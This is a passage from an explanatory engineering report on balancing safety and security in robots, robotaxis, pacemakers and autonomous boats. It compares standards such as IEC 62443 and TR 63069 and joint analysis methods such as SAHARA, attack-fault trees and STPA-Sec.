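The warehouse can fit a lock that blocks entry from outside but opens from inside with a mechanical push bar, which works without electricity. A switch on the bar stops the robots nearby, and a battery-powered alarm tells security staff that the door has opened. The fire service holds a physical key for entry from outside. An accomplice inside could still open the door for a thief, but the warehouse should accept that risk and rely on the alarm to alert staff.

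The right balance depends on the site. Where the security threat is high and the safety risk is low, NPSA lets security take priority, as long as the safety analysis shows that the restrictions are acceptably safe. Where the safety risk is high and the threat is low, the security rules may be weaker, and the security team must address the threats in other ways. If both are high, the site may need a special measure, such as a manual override of the security policy.

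### A security patch for a tested controller

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the welding cell's safety controller that lets an intruder change the stored stopping time. The manufacturer offers a software fix, but the integrator tested the cell with the old version. The new version might react more slowly or reset a value. The factory can install the fix immediately and rely on an untested safety function, or leave the published flaw open until the cell has been fully retested.

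BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025) calls the conflict between safety and security a fundamental challenge. Safety assurance is valid only while a system stays the same, but software has to change as people discover new weaknesses. A common answer is to leave the safety system alone and surround it with security that adapts. BSI considers this unworkable, partly because security also restricts how engineers can design the safety system. BSI is probably right about permanent arrangements, but an outer layer is still very useful when engineers need a few weeks for testing.

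The factory could handle the patch in three steps:

1. On the first day, it disconnects the remote-maintenance link or blocks the vulnerable service, and confirms that the emergency stop and separation monitoring still work.
2. The manufacturer explains what the patch changes. The integrator installs it on one cell and repeats the tests that the change could affect, including the measurement of reaction time.
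3. The factory updates the other cells, records the new checksum and keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

If attackers are already using the flaw and the factory cannot block them, it should stop the cell until the patch is in place.

The patch for the 465,000 pacemakers carried its own risk. The FDA reported that about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely in the manufacturer's earlier updates. At that rate, updating every pacemaker would disable about 14. With no known attacks, the FDA recommended that patients and doctors discuss the update at the next regular appointment. For patients who depended on constant pacing, it advised doctors to consider doing the update where a temporary pacemaker was available. A known attack in progress would have justified updating sooner.

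Good preparation makes this conflict less common. If the designer separates the networked software from the safety controller, many patches don't change the controller, so it doesn't need retesting. NPSA also asks companies to have enough people to review safety cases, so that patches don't wait for review.

Security software can also disrupt safety functions. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019) gives examples from railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. After a patch, security software could misclassify normal activity as an attack and block the interlocking. An expired certificate could lock staff out during an emergency.

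### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A fixed robot arm is usually safest when it stops, but a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance or a train. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

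Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic again over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in gridlock ran out of charge and obstructed the road for hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one car also drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

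In November a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego while the barriers were down and the warning lights flashing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* says that the car reversed through a barrier to get clear, and lists no collision with a train. Breaking the barrier was the right choice at that point, although the car should not have been on the tracks.

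The San Francisco stoppages came from a power cut and flat batteries, and no confirmed attack appears to have stopped a robotaxi fleet. But people have exploited the cars' caution without hacking anything. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2025 the software engineer Riley Walz arranged for about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at once.

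An intruder who could send a stop command to a whole fleet would cause far more disruption than one who could stop a single car. Suppose 1,000 cars stop in traffic, and 50 remote workers need three minutes to move each one. The last car would block the road for an hour. A faulty update that stopped the cars would cause the same delay, so the operator needs a recovery plan for both causes. BSI advises responding without waiting to learn the cause, because faults and attacks can look alike.

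Crash statistics can miss this kind of harm, because a patient whose ambulance is delayed by a robotaxi was not in a collision. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the regulator identified a pattern of such interference and demanded that manufacturers solve it. Texas is introducing licences and compulsory emergency response plans, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026).

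The engineering solution is to make the safe state a stop in a harmless place. A car should not enter a railway crossing until there is room on the far side. If it gets stuck anyway, it must be able to leave without anyone's approval. American rules generally require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives. A car that accelerates gently, at 1 metre per second squared, needs about 4.5 seconds to move 10 metres. That leaves about 15 seconds to decide, which is enough for the car's own computer but not for a request in a remote worker's queue. The car must also reserve enough battery charge to move out of the way.

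A fleet-wide stop command needs stronger protection than a passenger's stop button. The operator could require two employees to approve it, apply it to one district at a time and let each car pull over before stopping. Firefighters need a way to move a stalled car, but if a universal code leaked, an attacker could control every car. A manual control inside each car, limited to walking pace, would be much less useful to an attacker.

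The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. A general ability to get out of the way is therefore more useful than a list of places where a car must not stop.

### What the IEC rules settle

IEC 62443 has the clearest rule on these conflicts. *Industrial Communication Networks*, the Bureau of Indian Standards' synopsis of the Indian edition of Part 3-3, states that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. An *essential function* is one that maintains health, safety, the environment or the availability of the equipment. The synopsis warns that the way companies often install office security measures can cause such a loss.

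Part 3-3 applies the rule in detail. Accounts that people use for essential functions must not lock, even temporarily. Identity checks must not prevent a safety function from starting, and a flood of network traffic must not prevent it from acting. A password on the welding cell's emergency stop would therefore be wrong at any security level.

*Support for Essential Functions* (2026), from the European railway research partnership Europe's Rail, turns the rule into testable requirements. A component must limit the processing power, memory and network capacity that its security functions use, and it must operate normally after a flood of traffic. The paper recommends testing the limits by measuring the use of these resources over a long period, under both normal and heavy load.

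The rule leaves three matters to judgement. First, the company must decide which functions are essential. Rockwell Automation's *Develop Secure High Availability Systems* defines them in general terms for its products but makes customers responsible for identifying their own. Second, the definition includes both safety and availability, so it does not settle whether a machine should stop or keep running when the two conflict. Third, Part 3-3 allows a security measure to impair an essential function if a risk assessment supports it. The details may change, since ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to the part on components, modifies that part's clause on essential functions.

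IEC TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance instead of requirements. Hunter, a member of the IEC working group, explains its three principles:

- *Protection of safety implementations.* Security measures should protect safety functions from threats. Engineers should evaluate the safety functions on the assumption that those measures are effective.
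- *Protection of security implementations.* Safety measures should not bypass security, for example through an emergency password that an attacker could use.
- *Compatibility of implementations.* Security measures should not impair safety functions. A simulated attack on a live railway, for instance, could operate or block the interlocking by accident.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objected to the first principle because it assumes effective security while evaluating safety. Hunter concedes that the wording could have been better, but argues that nobody can predict how often attackers will succeed, so safety engineers have to rely on security specialists to reduce that risk first. That argument is reasonable for calculating a failure rate, but it is a poor reason to ignore what happens if security fails, because an engineer who never considers a falsified stopping time has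 no reason to add a physical limit.

Four months before the report was published, Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, also asked where any standard requires engineers to compare contradictory requirements and resolve them. The published report includes a section on trade-off analysis and places both risk assessments within a higher-level one. This gives engineers an opportunity to compare the requirements, but the three principles do not rank either safety or security above the other. NPSA is more definite. It says that companies must not dilute their safety responsibilities, and that their safety policy should require a record of each conflict, the decision and the reasons for it.

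| Conflict | What the rules settle | What the company must decide and record |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No login or lockout may block it | Who may restart the machine |
| Door without power | The lock must not defeat emergency procedures | How to detect and limit misuse of the exit |
| Security patch | The patch should not impair safety functions | How long to wait and which tests to repeat |
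| Stopping a vehicle | Very little, and IEC 62443 is written for industrial systems | Where the vehicle may stop and who may stop a fleet |

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures improve both safety and security. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) notes that two measures may support each other so well that one becomes superfluous. A hard-wired speed limit comes close to this. Suppose a separate circuit, which no software can change, holds a 100 kg warehouse robot to 0.3 metres per second whenever people are in the area. At that speed the robot has about 4.5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 110 at 1.5 metres per second. The limit works whether a sensor fails, a vision model misses someone or an intruder takes over the controller. It also allows more time for security checks, because the robot moves 6 centimetres during a 0.2-second message check instead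 of 30.

A physical key switch can also serve both safety and security. The safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant had a switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Turning the key would have obstructed the Triton intruders and also prevented a technician from loading the wrong program by mistake. Hunter suggests a one-way connection between a safety system and the equipment that monitors it, so that the equipment can receive readings without being able to send commands.

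Duplication is less dependable because a second controller may give an attacker another way in. NPSA warns that the net safety gain from redundancy may therefore be small.

Even a hard-wired limit needs to suit the machine's surroundings. A delivery robot limited to 0.3 metres per second would take 33 seconds to cross 10 metres of railway, longer than a 20-second warning.

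## Should safety and security be analysed separately or together?

Engineers have good reasons to keep safety and security calculations, specialists and files apart. Those reasons are much weaker for listing what could hurt someone, because two teams working separately can miss dangers that arise only from a fault and an attack together. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to combine the two analyses but have tried few of them on large machines. Their comparisons do not establish how much a joint analysis would find that two careful separate ones would miss.

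### The case for keeping them separate

Failure rates can describe many accidents, but attackers adapt, so past attacks are weak evidence about future ones. A single figure for both accidents and attacks would therefore look more exact than it was.

This is a strong reason not to add the two figures together, but a weaker reason to analyse safety and security separately, because much safety work doesn't use failure rates either. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for a programmer's mistake, and the test-distance calculation for cars holds only if the test drives resemble later use. Safety engineers handle such problems with reviews, tests and physical limits, all of which also help against attackers.

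Safety and security analysis also require different skills. Someone who can calculate a stopping distance may not know how to break into a controller. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1999 warning by Eames and Moffett that merging the two "could reduce developers' understanding of the system being analysed" and prevent a thorough analysis of either. Eames and Moffett added that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it aims to resolve. For example, if a form has only one box for risk, a team might enter "medium" for an emergency stop that needs a password. Nobody reading the form would see that the password improves security but makes the system much less safe.

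That is a good argument against giving both analyses to one person or putting them on one form. Two specialists can still meet to discuss their work while keeping their own methods. In a small firm, the same few engineers often do both jobs, so separating the analyses adds documents without adding expertise.

A more practical concern with combining the analyses is confidentiality. A robot maker may show its safety case to assessors, customers and, after an accident, investigators. A security analysis of the same robot describes how to break into it, so circulating it widely would help attackers. If the maker puts both in one file, it has to either restrict access to the safety case or leave out the details that make the security analysis useful.

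Safety engineers mostly need to know what an attacker could change, and seldom how. For example, knowing that anyone on the factory network can alter a robot arm's stopping time is enough to justify a physical limit on the arm, and engineers can be told this without being given any passwords. The main exception is checking whether two protections share a weakness, which requires seeing the details of both. A few people with access to those details can do that.

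Threats also change faster than certified designs, which is why the welding cell's controller was difficult to patch. Zhu and colleagues observe that industrial robots do not commonly get regular updates, partly because their owners want them to run without interruption. If one document held both the safety and security analyses, every new security flaw could reopen the safety approval.

Suppose a maker learns of 40 flaws a year in the software its robot uses, and two of them would let a stranger alter a safety setting. Reviewing the safety case for every flaw would waste a lot of work, but ignoring them all would be worse. The maker could instead list the safety case's security assumptions, such as "only the integrator can change the stopping time", and reopen the safety case when a flaw breaks one of them. The safety and security analyses would still be separate documents, but each team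 would have to know what the other relies on.

### The case for analysing them together

A worker's broken wrist is the same loss whether a sensor failed or an intruder changed a setting. Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* that the security of computer-controlled physical systems is "first and foremost a safety problem". They object that engineers usually treat it as ordinary computer security, defending against particular threats and often acting too late.

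An attack and an accident sometimes cause the same failure inside the machine. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can disrupt a laser distance sensor in the same way. An engineer deciding what a car should do when that sensor's readings stop making sense can usually choose one response for both causes.

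However, the argument from shared losses covers only part of security. The theft of a welding program injures nobody, so a joint analysis that starts from injuries could easily omit it. A company that uses this kind of analysis still needs another way to find threats to its data.

Joint analysis should also reveal conflicts between safety and security measures, such as a message check that delays a stop command, before anyone has built the machine. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of 33 papers by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, argues that engineers have to repeat more work the later they find such a conflict. This is plausible, and it is true of most engineering mistakes. But two separate teams can also find these conflicts without a joint method if they compare their plans early enough.

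The strongest argument for safety and security teams working together is that each can do its own part well and still get the wrong answer when faults and attacks combine.

### Two safety channels and one attacker

Suppose two distance sensors monitor the floor of the welding cell, and either one can stop the arm. Each fails to respond one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

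Real channels are never fully independent, because the same dust or voltage surge can affect both. IEC 61508 lets safety engineers correct for this with a *beta factor*, the share of failures that affect both channels at once. If each channel has a failure probability of 0.001 and the beta factor is 2%, the probability of a shared failure is 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. That is 20 times the 0.000001 probability that both would fail if they were independent. The correction covers accidental causes, and engineers cannot measure a beta factor for intruders.

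| Situation | Probability that neither sensor responds |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.000001 |
| 2% of failures affect both sensors | About 0.00002 |
| An attacker has disabled one sensor | 0.001 |
| An attacker has disabled both through a shared vulnerability | 1 |

If both sensors run the same software, one vulnerability may let an attacker disable both, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies. Sensors from two makers, with different software and passwords, would be harder to defeat. Even then, the second sensor only adds to the attacker's work, whereas the probabilities of accidental failure multiply. If each sensor takes three days to break into, breaking into both takes about six.

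The third row is easier to overlook. A security team might rate the loss of one sensor as minor because the other still works. The safety team might accept the pair because it assumes nobody has tampered with either. Both judgements are reasonable on their own, but an attack on a single sensor makes a dangerous failure 1,000 times more likely.

Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstration involving a mobile robot with this kind of shared weakness. Its laser scanners and emergency stop, which look like separate protections, both depended on one safety controller. The robot's Wi-Fi network and the controller both used default passwords. An intruder could download the controller's program, change it to ignore the scanners and load it back. The same access could disable the emergency stop of the robot, which can carry 250 kg. The manufacturer has since fixed the vulnerability.

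Sárosi describes a humanoid robot, TOCABI, whose designers also gave it two internal communication channels so that it could better tolerate disturbances. This is sensible protection against a bad connection, but if both channels run the same flawed software, an attacker may need to exploit only one flaw to compromise both.

### Separate analyses with agreed exchanges

The smallest change to existing practice is to keep the two analyses separate and specify when the teams must exchange results. Part 2 of ISO 26262, the standard covering malfunctions in cars, takes this approach by requiring a company to maintain communication between its functional safety and cybersecurity staff. An annex suggests what information they might exchange, but the standard does not prescribe a joint method.

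For automatic emergency braking, the exchanges could go as follows:

1. The safety team sends its list of hazards, including "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". The security team looks for attacks that would have that effect and finds the forged accelerator message.
2. The security team proposes a cryptographic code for the message. The safety team checks whether the code would delay braking.
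3. After the car goes on sale, each team tells the other when a repair, update or new flaw changes something the other has assumed.

When safety and security are analysed in parallel, specialists keep their own tools and the company can store the details of attacks separately. Lisova and colleagues consider parallel methods perhaps the easiest to introduce, but warn that the teams may need many rounds to reconcile their results. They also found that the step that combines the results needed improvement in the methods they reviewed.

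The teams can organise that step by asking how each safety measure affects each security measure. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses four answers: one depends on the other, they reinforce each other, they conflict, or they are independent. With 20 safety measures and 30 security measures, the teams would have to consider 600 pairs. At two minutes a pair, that would take 20 hours of meetings, which is tedious but reasonable for a car that will sell in the hundreds of thousands.

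The result still depends on whether the teams talk to each other. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes traditional safety and security work as mostly independent, with little interaction during development. In the sensor example, the safety team would have to share its list of hazards and also explain that its figure depends on the two sensors being independent and untampered.

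### Combined tables: SAHARA

SAHARA, short for "security-aware hazard and risk analysis", connects the two analyses through their ratings. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, developed it for cars by combining the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. Engineers go through the checklist for each part of the system. For emergency braking, they might write:

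| Kind of threat | Example | Could it injure someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be something else) | A device sends messages as if it were the accelerator pedal | Yes |
| Tampering | Someone changes the stored distance at which braking starts | Yes |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A mechanic changes a setting and deletes the record | Indirectly |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies the camera's pictures | No |
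| Denial of service | A flood of messages keeps the brake command from arriving | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | An entertainment app gains permission to send brake messages | Yes |

They then rate each threat by the equipment and knowledge it requires and by how serious its consequences could be, which helps them decide how much protection to add. Threats that could endanger life also go into the safety analysis, where engineers rate them for severity, exposure and controllability, as they would rate a broken part.

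The forged accelerator message therefore belongs with the short circuit from the earlier example, which received ASIL B. However, the team put exposure in class 3 because the car spends only part of its time close to crossing pedestrians. That reasoning suits a short circuit, which happens at a random moment, but an attacker can wait for a pedestrian. If the team raises exposure to class 4 for this reason, the total goes from 8 to 9 and the rating becomes ASIL C.

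SAHARA is fairly easy for car engineers to adopt because they already know half of it. The table also lists the threat to the camera's pictures, even though that threat injures nobody. But *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) contrasts SAHARA, which works through the system component by component, with methods that start from the whole system. A team using SAHARA could therefore carefully fill in a row for each of two sensors without noticing that the same password opens both.

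### Combined trees: faults and attacks in one diagram

A *fault tree* starts with an accident at the top and works down to its causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An *attack tree* does the same for an attacker's goal. Seven of the 14 modelling methods that Kolb and colleagues surveyed combine fault trees and attack trees.

For the welding cell, the top event could be "neither sensor detects the worker". Below it is an AND gate, because both sensors must miss the worker. Below each sensor is an OR gate, because it may break down or an intruder may silence it. The tree gives four combinations that lead to the top event:

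- Both sensors break down.
- Sensor A breaks down and an intruder silences sensor B.
- An intruder silences sensor A and sensor B breaks down.
- An intruder silences both.

Engineers call these combinations *minimal cut sets*, meaning that removing any one event from a combination would prevent the accident. A separate fault tree would contain only the first combination, and a separate attack tree only the last. The combined tree also produces the two mixed cases, even if nobody on either team had thought of them.

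The arithmetic is less straightforward because fault trees and attack trees treat OR gates differently. Suppose an intruder has two ways to silence a sensor, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success. Fault trees use the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. Attack trees use the larger figure, 0.3, because they assume that the attacker picks the option most likely to succeed. Engineers who merge the trees have to choose between the first rule, which suits an intruder who can try both ways independently, and the second, which suits one who gets a single attempt.

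Both kinds of tree also assume that the events at the bottom are independent. If one flaw affects both sensors, the engineer must draw it as a single event that leads to both branches. If an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting the flaw, the tree then gives a 1% chance of losing both sensors. An engineer who doesn't know that the sensors share the flaw may draw it as two separate events. The tree then multiplies the two probabilities and gives 0.01%, which is 100 times too low.

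*Attack-fault trees*, which Kumar and Stoelinga proposed in 2017, add time and resources. They can require events to happen in a certain order, such as an intruder entering the network before changing a setting, and can include a profile of the attacker's skills and budget. Software then simulates the tree to estimate, for example, how likely an attack is to succeed for a given cost. An integrator could use these estimates to compare two protections, provided it treats the probabilities of attack as assumptions and tries several values.

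Trees can also point engineers to the wrong attacks. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* says that using fault trees for threats helps practitioners understand some of an attacker's goals but may lead them to misidentify attack paths. Kolb and colleagues describe one likely reason, which is that some combined trees assume attackers want to trigger the failures the safety team has listed, when many want something else. A falsified stopping time is also easy to leave out of a tree, because every component in the cell still works.

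The published examples are small. The three attack-fault trees in the survey by Kolb and colleagues had 24, 6 and 5 gates. They found no large case study for any of the 14 methods, though many exist for safety and security separately. None of the methods had a new type of element to represent how safety and security affect each other. The trees may work well for a pair of sensors but become unmanageable for a whole factory, and there is little evidence either way.

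### Starting from unsafe commands: STPA-Sec

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a safety method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from what a machine's controllers tell it to do. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. In 2013 William Young and Leveson extended it to attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. The analysis has five steps:

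1. List the losses that nobody will accept, such as an injury to a worker.
2. List the hazards that could lead to them, such as the arm moving fast while a person is near.
3. Draw the controllers, the commands they give and the information they receive in return.
4. Ask when each command could be unsafe.
5. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, including attacks.

The analysis considers causes only in the last step. In the welding cell, the safety controller uses distances from the sensors, a picture of the floor from the vision model, and a stored stopping time. Its most important command is "stop", and the table lists the ways that command could lead to an injury.

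| How the stop command becomes unsafe | What happens | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The arm hits a crouching worker | The vision model misses the worker | An intruder replays pictures of an empty floor |
| The controller gives it at a bad moment | The arm stops while it is pressing a hand against a work piece | The sensor reports a person who is not there | An intruder forges a stop message |
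| The controller gives it too late | The arm is still moving when it reaches the worker | A technician entered too short a stopping time | An intruder shortened the stopping time |
| The controller ends it too soon | The arm restarts with someone in the cell | A pallet hides the worker from the camera | Someone restarts the arm with a stolen password |
| The arm does not carry it out | The arm keeps moving | The brakes are worn | An intruder blocks the message |

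The analyst then writes a rule for each row. The rule for the late stop could be that the stored stopping time must never be shorter than the real one. The integrator could enforce this with a test stop every morning, in which a separate device measures how long the arm takes to stop. If the arm takes longer than the stored value, say 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the device keeps the cell shut down. The test catches the technician's typing error, the intruder's change and brakes that have worn since installation. It would not catch a change an intruder made later in the day, so the stored value also needs protection after the test.

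The main advantage of STPA-Sec is that a team starting from the late stop can find a measure that works for several causes, including some it hasn't thought of. A team that started from threats would probably have proposed a better password, and one that started from failures might have proposed better brakes.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss information that does not affect how the machine moves. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) finds that the method identifies only security goals related to safety and may overlook confidentiality. In the welding cell, copying the welding programs changes no command, so it does not appear in the table. The table can also become very long when there are many commands and conditions to combine.

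### What the comparisons found

The most detailed comparisons concern a boat. Torkildson and colleagues applied three joint methods to Revolt, a 3-metre model of a cargo ship that weighs 257 kg. At the time it was under remote control and lacked the sensors to track other vessels. They used the methods in this order:

- *FMVEA* (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effect analysis) lists how each component could fail or come under attack.
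- *STPA with STPA-Sec* starts from unsafe commands.
- *CHASSIS* (combined harm assessment of safety and security for information systems) starts from descriptions of how people use the boat and how they might misuse it.

FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more problems involving several components or people, such as an operator setting a route while other ships are leaving the same dock. CHASSIS was good at finding steps that people did in the wrong order, but it relied more on the analyst's judgement.

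FMVEA appeared to be the quickest. Its first three activities took 18 hours, whereas drawing the control diagram for STPA alone took 30. Torkildson and colleagues caution that the hours and hazards are not directly comparable because the methods need such different inputs. The order of the methods probably affected the results too, since the team knew the boat better by the third. Because the study covered only one small boat and one team, it is better evidence about the kind of problem each method finds than about which method is best.

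A second study, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, tested whether ordinary security methods could fill the gaps in STPA-Sec. The team returned to the same boat and added five methods in turn:

| Method added to STPA-Sec | Extra threats or vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram, showing where information goes | 5 |
| Misuse cases, describing how someone could abuse the system | 2 |
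| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business-process diagram | 1 |
| Model of the people and services involved | 0 |

Most of the five came from missing encryption between components. The business-process diagram showed that a malicious operator could record keystrokes to learn how the boat manoeuvred and what it carried. The team had listed "loss of information" among its unacceptable losses at the start of the original analysis, but the method still led the team to focus on the boat's movements.

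When the team did the security analysis first, it identified four more connections that needed protection, such as the one between the video cameras and the controllers, where an attack could lead to an unsafe command. Torkildson and colleagues recommend a data-flow analysis before STPA and another after it. This is sensible advice, but a second analysis of the same boat was likely to find something new whatever the method. A fairer test would have given a new team the same amount of time to repeat the original method.

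*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoided part of this problem by having two teams work independently on the same conceptual autonomous ship. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other a method that traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy. Neither team could learn from the other, but if one team was more experienced, its method could look better than it was.

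*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* reports Wei's earlier comparison of STPA-Sec and CHASSIS on autonomous vehicles. STPA-Sec was stronger on organisations and the people in them, while CHASSIS focused more on what attackers and careless users might do. This fits the results from the boat reasonably well.

Most methods have had even less testing. Lisova and colleagues started with 13,711 search results from 2012 to 2017 and kept 33 papers. By their classification, 15 of these tried a method on a case study, 12 gave a worked example, five only sketched the idea, and one included an empirical study. Only five of the 33 came from industry. Lisova and colleagues ask whether joint methods find hazards and vulnerabilities at least as well as separate ones do. The boat, ship and vehicle studies leave this question open because they all compared joint methods only with each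 other.

A better experiment would use one robot cell with known faults, known vulnerabilities and a few dangers that arise only when a fault and a vulnerability combine. Some pairs of specialists would analyse it together and others separately, in the same number of hours. If the joint pairs found more of these combined dangers, and no fewer of the other problems, that would be good evidence for working together.

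### What recent reviews of robots add

Reviews of robots with AI mostly favour analysing safety and security together. Sárosi's review began with 3,973 records and kept 121 studies of humanoid safety, 50 of them from 2025. It recommends treating the two as dependent on each other instead of as separate design problems. It is weak support for any particular method, though, because it did not assess the studies' quality and covered only work in English.

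Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of humanoid cybersecurity, criticise earlier work for concentrating on single threats, such as false signals to a laser sensor, and overlooking how an attack on one component affects others. Feng and colleagues make a similar point with a model of four layers:

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cloud, edge and data | Updates, training data and remote services |
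| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning and control |
| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers and internal messages |
| Physical interaction | Sensors, motors and power supply |

A problem can move through the layers in either direction. A bad software update can disable a warehouse robot's collision protection, and a false reflection picked up by a sensor can lead the planner to choose a dangerous route. Feng and colleagues conclude that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can overlook risks from these interactions. They acknowledge that their layers are only one way to divide up such a machine.

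In a joint meeting, an engineer can use the layers to trace a harmful change from the update service down to the motors, asking at each layer what would stop it. This is easier than comparing 600 pairs of measures, but it could miss a conflict between two measures in the same layer.

The reviews mainly describe how problems could spread. They do not measure how often a joint analysis would have caught a problem that separate teams missed.

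A small integrator lacks the resources to use every method. For the welding cell, it could make the STPA-Sec table for the few commands that can hurt someone and draw one data-flow diagram to find threats to the welding programs. It should also ask what each pair of safety devices shares, including passwords, software, network connections and suppliers. Asking this takes little time, and in the mobile robot's case it would have led to the safety controller.
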